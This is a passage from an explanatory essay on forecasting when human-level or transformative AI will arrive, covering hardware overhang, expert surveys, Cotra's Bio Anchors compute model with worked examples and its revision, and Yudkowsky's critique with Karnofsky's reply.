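The billionfold figure is weaker evidence than it looks because, by Moravec's account, almost none of the growth in hardware before 1990 reached AI programs, and those years make up half of Sandberg's period. After 1990 the programs ran on faster machines every year. The growth became much steeper from 2012, and the compute in the largest training runs grew about 11.5-fold a year from 2012 to 2018. In her 2020 talk *Reasons you might think human-level AI is unlikely to happen soon*, Asya Bergal, then at AI Impacts, describes how researchers moved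 neural networks onto graphics processors and then used hundreds of them at once. AI researchers who were surveyed also said that progress had recently sped up. Shulman and Sandberg wrote just before the years when the link between hardware and performance was easiest to see.

### How large an overhang could be

If hardware keeps improving while researchers look for the software, the result is a hardware overhang, a term people use in several ways. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* uses it to mean that enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems exists by the time someone develops the software. *Taboo "compute overhang"* reports that when the author asked some friends what the term meant, their answers differed. The most common was that there is already enough hardware for human-level AI, which the author considers a useless concept. The post suggests that people should probably avoid the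 term or define it each time they use it. Its best candidate for a single standard meaning is how quickly developers could scale up the largest training runs.

Shulman and Sandberg's argument depends more on the size of the overhang than on whether one exists. Suppose the software arrives L years after a given budget can first buy enough hardware to run one human-level system. If price-performance grows by a factor of g each year, the same budget will run g^L systems when the software arrives. With g at 1.5, roughly the recent rate, a ten-year lag gives 58 systems, a twenty-year lag about 3,300 and a thirty-year lag about 190,000.

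There may be an overhang even if the software isn't late, because training a system takes far more hardware than running it. *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* (devrandom, 2024), a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that if a method like that of today's language models produced AGI, the training hardware could run around a million copies at once. The figures from earlier sections give a similar result. A cluster that performs 10^26 FLOP in four months runs at about 10^19 FLOP/s. It could run 10,000 human-level systems if each needs 10^15 FLOP/s, Carlsmith's central estimate, or a million if each needs only 10^13, the bottom of his mechanistic range.

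### Why a late arrival would be more abrupt

Sandberg assumed that an AI's effective intelligence is proportional to its hardware, because more hardware lets it run faster, think harder or exist in more copies. If hardware is the bottleneck, the first human-level AI will use about as much of it as its developers can afford, leaving little for extra copies. AI's influence will then at first grow only as fast as the supply of chips. If software is the bottleneck, developers will have plenty of spare hardware when the software works, and could run thousands of copies almost at once.

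People who expect the software soon should therefore expect a gradual transition, and those who expect it late should expect a sudden one. Sandberg thought it was hard to argue coherently for a transition that was both late and smooth. He considered a sudden transition dangerous because, after decades of disappointment, most societies would be unprepared for a breakthrough and would have little time to make the systems safe.

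Salamon (2011), also of the Singularity Institute, made a similar case for a fast transition. She wrote that most AI researchers at the time suspected software was the bottleneck. If they were right, there might be enough hardware to run the first human-level AIs much faster than human brains, and developers could also copy them.

Training an AI takes much more computing power than running it, which weakens the half of Sandberg's argument about an early arrival. He pictured a project whose computer could barely run its AI. But a project that has just finished a huge training run still has the computer it used, and can run many copies of the AI on it. An early arrival might therefore be abrupt too.

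The serial bottlenecks that delay human-level AI could also slow progress after it arrives, which is in tension with the case for a sudden late arrival. If 10,000 researchers can't do in one year what 1,000 do in ten, then 10,000 copies of an AI researcher may not be able to either. Running each copy faster would shorten the thinking but not the experiments. AI systems might avoid this slowdown if they were better than people at having the rare ideas. Thorstad (2024) argues more broadly, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, that the prediction that self-improving AI will quickly far surpass people rests on growth assumptions that lack sufficient support.

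For human-level AI to arrive suddenly, nearly complete software must also be of little use. If programs improve gradually, companies will buy hardware to run the weaker versions, and human-level AI will have to compete with those versions for chips. This seems closer to what is happening now, since AI companies already spend billions of dollars running systems that are below human level.

### What a hardware ceiling would change

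Suppose that in ten years, at the current growth rate, a given budget will buy enough compute to run a human-level system, but the software will take 40 years to develop however much compute researchers have. Human-level AI needs both the hardware and the software, so it would arrive at the later date, in 40 years.

| Hardware growth | Hardware ready | Human-level AI arrives | Systems the budget can then run |
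|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold a year throughout | Year 10 | Year 40 | 190,000 |
| Half as fast (1.22-fold a year) | Year 20 | Year 40 | 58 |
| 1.5-fold a year, stopping in year 10 | Year 10 | Year 40 | 1 |
| 1.5-fold a year, stopping in year 5 | Never | Only with more efficient software or a budget 7.6 times larger | None |

The first three rows have the same arrival date. As long as the hardware is ready before the software, a ceiling or slowdown in hardware shrinks the overhang but doesn't change the date. Halving the rate of hardware progress reduces the number of systems from 190,000 to 58.

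On this view, a hardware ceiling could make the transition safer. Sandberg mentioned deliberately slowing Moore's law as a possible precaution, though he doubted that anyone would want to. His alternatives were to remove the software bottleneck early, which he thought very hard, or to speed up work on brain emulation (scanning a brain and simulating it). Emulation might arrive while hardware was still scarce, but a delay in neuroscience could create a hardware overhang there too.

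The table assumes that the software date doesn't depend on hardware. This is the weakest part of the argument, because researchers use computers to look for better software.

### Why more compute might not be enough

In her 2020 talk, Bergal examined three reasons people had given her for thinking that human-level AI was far off: experts disagree that it is near, compute will run out first, and current methods won't produce it. She didn't claim that these were the most common reasons.

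Bergal's concern about compute was mostly about money. She estimated that the largest training run of 2018 cost about $10 million and that the most anyone might spend was $200 billion, or 1% of US GDP. At 11.5-fold a year, that 20,000-fold increase takes four years, so higher spending alone could have kept the trend going only until 2022. She didn't expect price-performance to make up the difference, so her best guess was that growth would slow. By Epoch AI's figures, it has slowed to about fivefold a year since 2020. Bergal wasn't sure that slower growth in compute would slow AI much, since better algorithms might compensate.

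She divided the doubts about current methods into practical ones, which concern money and effort, and fundamental ones. Neural networks might automate a few easy tasks and then lose investors' interest, perhaps because many jobs prove as hard to automate as driving. Returns might also diminish. Much depends on whether human-level AI requires automating jobs one by one or building one general system that can then learn most of them.

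The fundamental doubts are that neural networks may be unable to build the causal models people reason with, may not handle hierarchical structure, may lack the knowledge of the world that people are born with, and might need data that nobody can collect. If any of these doubts is right, performance will level off below the human level. The required compute R in the waiting-time formula then has no finite value for current methods, so the growth rate of compute doesn't matter. The date depends on when someone finds a different method, and there is no trend for predicting that.

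Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta for many years, is the best-known supporter of this position. In September 2026 he called large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence*. The underlying objection, as described in the newsletter *AGI Forecasting*, is that today's models match patterns in text but lack a world model, and making them bigger would not provide one. A world model is an internal picture of how things behave that lets even simple animals predict what will happen next.

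In 2020, Bergal thought there was too little evidence to call the methods fundamentally insufficient, though she said she lacked the expertise to judge such claims. She expected the next five years to help settle the question. Language models have since done programming tasks that take a skilled person hours, which is evidence against the strongest doubts. But a method can improve for years before it levels off, and success at programming is weak evidence of success at tasks that depend on understanding the physical world.

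One reply to LeCun is that a new method is necessary, but compute helps people find it. If there are many plausible ideas and most are too expensive to test, cheaper compute lets researchers test more of them. Sandberg himself listed evolving new algorithms among the things that better hardware had made possible. AI companies also behave as though they believe this. At OpenAI in 2024, final training runs used less than a tenth of the compute for research and development. Some improvements show their full value only in large runs, as the transformer seems to have done, so researchers with small computers might test the right idea and discard it.

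If this reply is right, a hardware ceiling delays the software too, and the third row of the table is too optimistic. By how much depends on what kind of idea is missing. Compute helps most when researchers can list candidate ideas and experiments can identify the good ones. It helps much less if nobody has thought of the right idea, or if companies use their compute on variants of a method that can't work. LeCun's position is compatible with rapid progress in language models and little progress toward whatever should replace them.

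The software and hardware requirements may not be completely separable. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, a forecast that multiplies the probabilities of necessary steps, gives the algorithms step 60%. A commenter asked whether the other 40% meant that the algorithms of 2043 would fail no matter how much compute and time they had. If not, some of that 40% covers cases in which the algorithms would work but need too much compute, and the forecast already accounts for compute separately.

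### What AI researchers say drove progress

For its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), AI Impacts asked machine-learning researchers how much hardware matters. It contacted about 4,271 people who had published at two major conferences in 2021, and 738 (17%) responded. Each respondent saw a random selection of questions, so fewer people answered any single one. Five questions described a past in which AI research had received less of some input, then asked, "How much less progress in AI capabilities would you expect to have seen?"

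| What respondents had to imagine | Median reduction in progress |
|---|---|
| Hardware costs had fallen by a factor of 5 instead of 20 | 60% |
| Half as much progress in AI algorithms over the past decade | 50% |
| Half as much effort on the size and availability of training datasets | 50% |
| Half as much research funding | 35% |
| Half as much researcher effort | 25% |

Hardware ranks first, but the questions assume reductions of different sizes. The hardware question makes computing four times as expensive as it really was, while the funding question only halves budgets. If halving funding leaves 65% of the progress, halving it twice leaves 42%, a loss of 58%, which is almost the same as the loss in the hardware question. The algorithms question differs from both because it halves a result of research rather than an input to it.

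The 60% is also surprisingly high. Suppose progress in capabilities followed the logarithm of compute and cheaper hardware were its only cause. A fivefold fall in cost is 54% of a twentyfold fall on a logarithmic scale, so the slower decline would have removed 46% of the progress. The median respondent expected a larger loss than that, and also attributed large losses to the other inputs. Perhaps respondents thought the inputs depend on one another, or some results appear only above a certain amount of compute. They may also have given only rough answers.

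In late 2023 AI Impacts and its collaborators repeated the questions in a larger survey of 2,778 researchers, about 15% of those contacted. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that a slower fall in computing costs again had the largest estimated effect. Researcher effort again had the smallest, this time along with algorithmic progress. The estimated effects of the five inputs were fairly similar, which they take as evidence against the common belief that cheap computing is the dominant driver. They also suspect that some respondents misread the questions, because unusually many answered exactly 0% or 100%.

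These answers don't support the view that software alone drove recent progress. They don't refute LeCun either, because the questions concern only the past decade. Hardware could have driven most of the progress since 2013 and still be unable to supply what is missing.

Researchers surveyed in 2023 also estimated what would follow once machines outperformed people at every task. Their median estimates were a 20% chance of explosive technological progress within two years, an 80% chance of it within 30 years, and a 10% chance of machines becoming vastly better than people within two years. The medians were nearly the same in 2016, when respondents' forecasts for human-level machines centered on the 2060s. Many respondents therefore seem to expect the late but smooth transition that Sandberg found hard to defend.

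### What experts say about the date

Researchers' estimates of how far software has come vary widely. Bergal describes a small survey by Robin Hanson, who asked AI experts with at least 20 years in their subfields how much of the distance to human-level AI those 20 years had covered. They mostly said 5 to 10%, a pace at which the whole distance would take 200 to 400 years. In an AI Impacts survey, people with at least two years' experience answered a similar question, and their answers implied 36 years. Even the more experienced respondents in that survey gave answers that implied about 140 years. Bergal attributes the difference to progress having been slow for a long time and then speeding up, so that the forecast depends on how many years one extrapolates from.

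The wording of a question matters about as much. In the 2023 survey, researchers who were asked when human-level machines would have a 50% chance of existing gave dates 17 years away, while those who were asked for probabilities by fixed years gave answers that implied a date 34 years away. The combined forecast was 2047, 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey.

The same researchers predicted too late a date for at least one software milestone. According to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, respondents in 2022 expected AI to write simple Python code by around 2027. In 2023 they moved the date to 2025, although AI could certainly do it by 2024 and possibly already could when they answered.

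The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports more recent forecasts, which the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel collected in April and May 2026. The panel regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, people in industry and policy, and superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions. The Institute's definition of AGI is demanding. A commercially available system must outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every primarily non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, and cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labor.

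The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most panelists would agree that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

The answers therefore imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (half of 80%), not an even chance. They reach 50% in about 2057 if the probability rises evenly between 2050 and 2065. The question is also about what the panel will agree on, which may lag behind what exists. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* criticizes the reporting of an earlier question for similarly confusing how likely rapid progress is with how panelists will later vote on it.

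The panel may be too cautious, at least about programming. It forecast how long a software task AI could complete with 80% success by the end of 2026, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The median expert said 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR, which measures AI capabilities, put Anthropic's Mythos model at 3.1 hours.

Hardware matters to the Institute's question because the question includes a cost condition. A system that could do all the work but cost 50 times as much as people would not count until it became ten times cheaper to run. If hardware price-performance improved 1.5-fold a year, that alone would cut the cost tenfold in 5.7 years.

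It is less clear whether the panelists had hardware in mind. The Institute asked them what would enable or block AGI by 2040, but its summary doesn't list their answers, so the medians can't be counted as support for either side. An earlier survey, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, included separate questions about building very large data centers. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) analyzed 1.7 million words of panelists' explanations for fast and slow forecasts. They found that the great majority of forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' warnings of imminent superintelligence, and that about half of the variation came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty.

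## Cotra's Bio Anchors model: a date from compute requirements

Unlike the expert surveys, the Bio Anchors forecast accounts for hardware explicitly at every step. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, a draft report, Open Philanthropy researcher Cotra (2020) estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI (TAI) system with 2020 methods, and then how soon a developer could afford that much. Her forecast uses the waiting-time formula, but replaces R with a probability distribution and forecasts each source of compute growth separately. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Open Philanthropy co-founder Holden Karnofsky found it the most informative forecast of its kind, though he considered its many uncertain assumptions a weakness.

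Cotra pictures transformative AI as a single trained system, run in many copies, that raises economic growth from roughly 3% a year to 30%. Unlike human-level AI, this milestone is defined by effects rather than abilities, but she thinks reaching it would take something close to human ability. The system would have to replace workers across a wide range of jobs or do the hardest parts of science and engineering. Either way, it would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as a person does.

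Bio Anchors gives the date when the compute for one such training run becomes affordable. In a summary of the report, Epoch AI calls training one giant system an unusually brute-force approach, so the date is a soft upper bound on when transformative AI will arrive by any route.

### From a brain to a training run

Four of Cotra's six anchors assume a system whose computing speed is based on the brain's. She multiplies Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain, 10^15 FLOP/s, by ten because the network designs of 2020 seemed less efficient than the brain's. This gives a central estimate of 10^16 FLOP per subjective second. A subjective second is the time a system takes to process as much data as a person processes in a second, which for a language model means three or four words.

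Cotra next estimated the number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. Typical networks performed 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter in each pass over an input. She thought 0.1 to 10 passes a second would be enough, since people speak about 2.5 words a second and take about a quarter of a second to react. Multiplying the two ranges gives 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second, so a network running at 10^16 FLOP/s would have between 10^13 and 10^17 parameters. She centered her estimate on 3 × 10^14, slightly below the number of synapses in a human brain.

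Bigger networks also need more training data. Her formula for the whole training run is

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α,

where F is the FLOP per subjective second, P is the number of parameters, and K × P^α is the number of data points needed. H is the effective horizon length, the number of subjective seconds that each data point takes. In a worked example she uses K = 1,700 and α = 0.8. With these values, 3 × 10^14 parameters require about 6.5 × 10^14 data points, or roughly two per parameter. If each data point takes one second, training takes about 6.5 × 10^30 FLOP.

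Cotra's worked example is a much smaller network that could learn an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person. She assumes that each data point is an hour of play and that the network needs to be between a bee's brain and a mouse's in size, with 3 × 10^9 parameters and 10^11 FLOP per subjective second. The formula gives about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train it. At her 2020 price of 10^17 FLOP per dollar, that would have cost $200 million, which she thought explained why nobody had trained one.

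### Why longer tasks need more compute

The effective horizon length is the amount of experience needed to tell whether a change to the network has made it better or worse. A language model's next-word predictions can be scored immediately, but if a system learns by running a business, it might take months before a decision can be judged. Since the network has to run for the whole period to produce one data point, year-long tasks take about 30 million times as much training compute as one-second tasks.

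Cotra called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty and considered anything from one second to several years plausible. She expected short horizons to be enough for a lot of useful work, such as customer service, scheduling and routine programming. These jobs break into short, repetitive pieces that are easy to check.

Her argument for a long horizon begins with how inefficiently networks learn. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, trained on as much text as a person could read in about 3,000 years, yet it was much less useful than a person in almost every job that involves language. The standard training method, which adjusts the parameters slightly after each batch of examples, had not become dramatically more efficient in decades. She therefore guessed that a transformative system would have to acquire a better way of learning during training, a process researchers call meta-learning.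 Animals apparently got their way of learning from evolution, which compares individuals over whole generations. It might likewise take months or years of experience to tell which of two networks learns better.

She also lists ways that developers might shorten the horizon. They can reward behavior that people expect to bring benefits later, as parents do when they praise a child for brushing their teeth. They can train a system to take short steps of reasoning and chain them together. Some long-term lessons may also be simple enough to learn from a few examples. OpenAI's program for the game Dota 2 could learn with a horizon of about two minutes, although games last about 20, because its fast combat made up for mediocre strategy.

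If a system needs a mixture of short and long tasks, a few long ones can account for most of the average horizon. If 1% of the training data consists of year-long tasks, the average is at least 3.65 days, even if every other task takes a second. In another of her examples, a fixed share of the data goes to one-second tasks, the same share of the remainder to ten-second tasks, and so on up to tasks of about 32 years. The average horizon is 15 minutes if that share is 80% and 4.4 years if it is 20%.

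Cotra divides the possibilities into three neural-network anchors, each covering a thousandfold range:

- Short horizon: 1 second to 17 minutes, with a median of 32 seconds.
- Medium horizon: 17 minutes to 12 days, with a median of about 9 hours.
- Long horizon: 12 days to 32 years, with a median of about a year.

Cotra's median training requirements are 10^31, 3 × 10^34 and 10^38 FLOP for the short, medium and long horizons. She calculated them from probability distributions. Putting single middle values into the formula instead gives results 2 to 20 times higher, which is a small difference compared with the seven orders of magnitude between the short and long horizons.

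### The genome, lifetime and evolution anchors

The genome anchor keeps the brain's speed and year-long tasks but assumes far fewer parameters (7.5 × 10^8, the number of bytes in the human genome). The idea is that evolution searched through compact genomes that build brains, not through all possible brains, and researchers might be able to do something similar. The median requirement is 3 × 10^33 FLOP.

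Cotra doubted that researchers could soon design a network that did so much computation with so few parameters. If they could, the video-game learner would have needed only 2.7 × 10^23 FLOP and cost less than $3 million, yet nobody had built one. She found it more plausible that the size of the genome indicates how much a network has to learn from long tasks, and that the network learns the rest from short ones.

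For the lifetime anchor, Cotra counted the computation that a person's brain performs while they grow up. A brain that performs 10^15 FLOP/s for 10^9 seconds, or about 32 years, performs 10^24 FLOP. She raised this a thousandfold, to 10^27, for three reasons. GPT-3 had already trained on about 100 lifetimes' worth of reading, and people may be born with knowledge that a network would have to learn. Comparisons with other technologies suggested that artifacts take 1,000 to 100,000 times as many resources to make as their natural counterparts.

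The evolution anchor counts the computation done by every nervous system since the first neurons appeared, about 10^16 seconds ago. Cotra assumes that 10^21 animals were alive at any time and that the average one performed about 10^4 FLOP/s, like a nematode worm. Together they performed 10^25 FLOP/s, or 10^41 FLOP in total. Training would take this much computation if people were no better than natural selection at designing learning systems.

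### Combining the anchors

Cotra then weighted each anchor by her probability that it best describes the compute needed with 2020 methods. Some summaries list only four anchors, with the three neural-network anchors combined into one.

| Anchor | What it is based on | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain's computation from birth to age 32, adjusted upward | 10^28 | 5% |
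| Short horizon | A brain-sized network learning tasks that take seconds or minutes | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | A network as fast as a brain, with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | A brain-sized network learning tasks that take hours or days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | A brain-sized network learning tasks that take months or years | 10^38 | 15% |
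| Evolution | All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | More compute than the evolution anchor implies | No estimate | 10% |

The lifetime anchor's median is 10^28 FLOP rather than 10^27 because Cotra ruled out amounts of compute that developers had already used. The largest training run she knew of, for DeepMind's StarCraft program AlphaStar, used about 10^23 FLOP and cost around $1 million. She reasoned that if that had been enough for transformative AI, some company would have built it. She set the probability below 10^23 to zero and reduced it between 10^23 and 10^27, by less at higher values. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and 10% of the short-horizon anchor's.

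Cotra treated the long-horizon anchor as a default that was probably too high, and gave about an 80% chance that its compute requirement, or a lower one, would be enough. As a rough check, she compared AI systems with animals. Her framework implied that the systems of 2020 should be much less capable than mice and only somewhat more capable than bees, which she thought was not obviously wrong.

The last row covers the case in which every anchor is too low. Cotra thought someone could defend giving this row a probability of 25%, but not 50%. Training AlphaStar took less computation than evolution performed in a single second, yet the earliest animals with neurons couldn't play StarCraft. A training run on the scale of the evolution anchor would also be so far beyond anyone's experience that she didn't think even experts could be confident it would fail. To calculate dates, she assumed that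 if the last row is right, transformative AI won't arrive this century.

The first three anchors have a combined weight of 35%, and adding the medium-horizon anchor brings the total to 65%. The median of the combined distribution is therefore somewhere near 3 × 10^34 FLOP, about 300 billion times AlphaStar's training compute. But the anchors' medians span 13 orders of magnitude, and the weights are judgments, which Cotra wrote may differ from person to person.

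### What developers can afford

The other half of Bio Anchors forecasts how close developers can get to meeting these requirements between 2025 and 2100. Each of the three trends changes at a steady rate at first, then flattens as it approaches a ceiling.

| Trend | Value in 2025 | Initial rate | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price-performance | 4 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar | Doubles every 2.5 years | 10^24 FLOP per dollar |
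| Spending on the largest training run | $1 billion | Doubles about every 2 years | 1% of the largest country's GDP, which grows 3% a year |
| Algorithmic progress | Depends on the anchor | Requirement halves every 2 to 3.5 years | A reduction of between about 30-fold and 100,000-fold |

Hadshar, in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, quotes Cotra's reasons for these figures. Price-performance had grown more slowly between 2008 and 2018 than before, but the older, faster trend had lasted much longer and had survived several changes of hardware, so she chose a rate between the two. The ceiling allows a further gain of about six orders of magnitude. The improvements to silicon that she could foresee led to a plateau, but she was willing to bet that computing would eventually get past it, through optical computing or something nobody had thought of. She thought the hardware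 forecasts were the ones in her report most likely to be "knowably mistaken", because she had neither interviewed hardware experts nor read the industry's technical forecasts.

To estimate spending, she considered how much a technology company could raise if it believed it could build transformative AI. The largest ones had $50 billion to more than $100 billion in cash and were worth around ten times as much. If they borrowed 10% to 50% of their market value, they could spend hundreds of billions of dollars on one project by 2040. Salaries, data and smaller experiments would take much of that, so she estimated $100 billion would be left for the final training run. She based the ceiling of 1% of GDP on two earlier megaprojects. The Manhattan Project cost about 1.7% of one year's US GDP, spread over five years, and the Apollo program cost about 3.6% over its four peak years.

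Cotra spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other part of her forecast, and her evidence for it came mainly from image recognition. A 2019 program could match the best one from 2012 with 1/44 of the training compute, so the requirement had halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can optimize directly for an image benchmark but cannot yet test whether a new method reduces the compute needed to train transformative AI. She also assumed more room for improvement under the anchors that required more compute.

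### The resulting probabilities

Hadshar reports that, with these inputs, the chance that the compute for transformative AI will be affordable is about 8% by 2030, 46% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. Epoch AI's summary puts the chance at 10% by 2031 and 50% by 2052. Cotra gave her own median as 2050, a round number that avoids implying too much precision. Her more aggressive inputs gave a median of 2040, and her conservative inputs gave 2090.

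Of the remaining 22% in 2100, ten percentage points come from the case in which all the anchors are too low. The rest comes from requirements that developers still can't afford by then because of the ceilings. If 1% of US GDP was $200 billion in 2020 and grows 3% a year, it will be about $2.1 trillion in 2100. At 10^24 FLOP per dollar, that buys about 2 × 10^36 FLOP, the largest training run possible this century in Bio Anchors.

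Cotra thought the forecast's early probabilities were probably too high, because the model ignores obstacles other than compute, such as regulation. She thought the later ones were probably too low, because within 50 years researchers would probably find approaches that don't rely on scaling up the methods of 2020.

### One path by hand

The medium-horizon anchor, which has the largest weight, requires 3 × 10^34 FLOP with the methods of 2020. Better methods halve this requirement every two years until about 2040, when it is a thousand times smaller, at 3 × 10^31 FLOP. In 2025, $1 billion buys 4 × 10^26 FLOP, at 4 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar. For simplicity, this example assumes that each trend continues at a constant rate until it reaches its ceiling, and that spending grows evenly from $1 billion in 2025 to $100 billion in 2040.

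| Year | FLOP per dollar | Spending | Compute available | Compute required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 4 × 10^17 | $1 billion | 4 × 10^26 | 5 × 10^33 |
| 2030 | 1.6 × 10^18 | $4.6 billion | 7 × 10^27 | 9 × 10^32 |
| 2035 | 6.4 × 10^18 | $22 billion | 1.4 × 10^29 | 1.7 × 10^32 |
| 2040 | 2.6 × 10^19 | $100 billion | 2.6 × 10^30 | 3 × 10^31 |
| 2045 | 10^20 | $420 billion | 4 × 10^31 | 3 × 10^31 |

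The available compute passes the requirement in 2044. Cotra's own median is several years later, partly because her trends slow before they reach their ceilings. In 2025 the available compute falls short of the requirement by a factor of about 13 million. Better methods reduce this gap by a factor of about 180, higher spending by about 370 and cheaper computation by about 200, so the three trends contribute similar amounts.

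### Stopping the price decline early

Suppose price-performance stops improving in 2030, at 1.6 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar. The required 3 × 10^31 FLOP would cost $19 trillion, close to US GDP in 2020. Spending reaches its ceiling of 1% of GDP in about 2045, at just over $400 billion, and then grows only 3% a year. At that pace, developers can't afford the training run until the 2170s.

The same calculation for each anchor's median gives these dates:

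| Anchor | Requirement after all algorithmic progress | Price decline continues | Stops in 2040 | Stops in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^26 | 2028 | 2028 | 2028 |
| Short horizon | 3 × 10^29 | 2036 | 2036 | 2042 |
| Genome | 3 × 10^30 | 2043 | 2045 | 2096 |
| Medium horizon | 3 × 10^31 | 2044 | 2080 | After 2100 |
| Long horizon | 10^34 | 2063 | After 2100 | After 2100 |
| Evolution | 10^36 | 2078 | After 2100 | After 2100 |

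If compute prices keep falling, developers can afford the median requirement of every anchor before 2100, and the anchors have a combined weight of 90%. If the decline stops in 2030, they can afford only the first three, which have a combined weight of 35%. These totals are crude because they ignore the spread around each median. The full forecast gives 78% by 2100 rather than 90%.

How long a hardware ceiling delays the forecast date depends on the compute requirement. Under the short-horizon anchor, an early end to falling prices delays the date by six years, because spending can still grow to compensate. Under the medium-horizon anchor, the date can slip by 36 years even if prices stop falling only four years before the training run would have become affordable, because spending reaches its ceiling soon afterwards. If developers were willing to spend 2.6% of GDP instead of 1%, they could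 afford that training run in 2048. The hardware ceiling causes long delays only when spending is also firmly limited. Cotra's own ceiling of 10^24 FLOP per dollar is much less restrictive, since price-performance wouldn't reach it until 2078 at her initial rate of improvement.

Slower growth can have a similar effect without any ceiling. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which superforecasters predicted several of the trends that Bio Anchors uses. Their median predictions implied that compute prices would halve every 4.1 years. They also implied that spending on the largest training run would start at $35 million in 2024 and double only every 8.4 years. Hadshar put these figures into Bio Anchors and left the training requirements unchanged. The median date moved to about 2090, and the probability by 2050 fell to about 20%, even though the superforecasters predicted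 faster algorithmic progress than Cotra. Slower growth in spending accounted for more of the change than any other input.

### The 2022 revision

In August 2022 Cotra moved her median from 2050 to 2040. Hadshar quotes three corrections to her estimate of price-performance:

- She had used Nvidia's V100 as her reference chip, but the A100, released in late 2020, delivered two to three times as much computation per dollar.
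- She had used the public rental price, but large companies paid two to three times less.
- She had assumed that training runs use about a third of a chip's peak speed, and developers had since raised this to around half.

Together these changes raised her figure for 2025 almost tenfold, from 4 × 10^17 to 3.8 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar. But after a fall in technology stocks, she thought a billion-dollar training run by 2025 was somewhat less likely.

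In the medium-horizon path, the higher price-performance moves the crossing from 2044 to 2040. Cheaper hardware therefore explains about four of the ten years, and the rest must have come from other changes in her view. Many forecasters have since moved to earlier dates too. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* puts the dates now under discussion between the late 2020s and the 2040s and describes a date in the 2050s as no longer plausible.

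## The dispute over Bio Anchors and how its forecast has fared

Critics disputed Cotra's forecast long before anyone could check it against data. Some rejected using the brain to estimate how much computation a machine would need. Others accepted the method but thought the answer depended on a few growth rates that Cotra had guessed. There are now six years of data relevant to both criticisms.

### Yudkowsky's case against biological estimates

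The broadest attack came from Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, an imagined dialogue in which he argues with Moravec, Kurzweil and Open Philanthropy in turn. He thinks brains and AI systems use computation so differently that we can learn almost nothing about one from a figure for the other. He points out that a brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would forecast human-level AI for the year when engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts. People see that this comparison fails because they know how brains and chips use energy. Nobody knows how the brain uses computation or how the first human-level AI will, but Yudkowsky expects that anyone who did would find comparing their computation just as useless.

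He accepts that compute matters. In his account, the arrival date of human-level AI depends on how much compute is available, how much researchers know about building minds, and how much compute a human-level system needs at each level of knowledge. That required compute, R in the waiting-time formula, falls as knowledge grows, and human-level AI arrives when the rising supply of compute reaches it. Of these quantities, forecasters can plot only the supply of compute. The brain shows how much computation evolution needed, using methods unlike any engineer's.

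Yudkowsky also expects R to fall faster than biological estimates allow. He recalls someone calculating, in about 2006, that evolution had performed around 10^43 operations to produce the human brain, and concluding that AGI was a long way off. Researchers then learned to train large neural networks by gradient descent, the method Cotra assumed, which adjusts parameters gradually and takes far less computation than repeating evolution. Few people in 2006 could have named gradient descent, but Yudkowsky thinks anyone could have predicted that researchers would find a method that needed less computation. He expected them to find a more efficient alternative to Cotra's training runs too, especially with 30 years to look.

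Cotra had assumed that better methods would halve the compute requirement every 2 to 3.5 years. Yudkowsky applied a similar rate to the past. It implied that researchers could have matched GPT-2, a 2019 language model, with 2017 methods and twice the compute, and could have played professional-level Go with 2006 methods and 8 to 16 times the compute of DeepMind's AlphaGo. He found this implausible because older methods couldn't make good use of more compute. In 2007, for example, the winning entry in Netflix's film-recommendation contest averaged 107 models, since nobody knew how to get a better result by training one much larger model. If an old method stops improving as compute grows, no amount of extra compute will let it match a better new one.

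Yudkowsky was also suspicious of the date because it fit Platt's law, a half-joking generalization that forecasters always put human-level AI 30 years away. Cotra's 2020 report had a median of 2050. Yudkowsky expected it sooner but avoided giving a date of his own. Scott Alexander's 2022 post *Biological Anchors* notes that Yudkowsky once gave the economist Bryan Caplan even odds on 2030, though not entirely seriously.

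### Karnofsky's reply

In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Karnofsky answered that Yudkowsky was attacking assumptions Cotra had explicitly avoided. She had estimated when one very expensive route to transformative AI would become affordable. If developers found a cheaper route first, transformative AI could arrive sooner, so her date would still serve as a soft upper bound. Karnofsky had already made this case in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, where he agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard.

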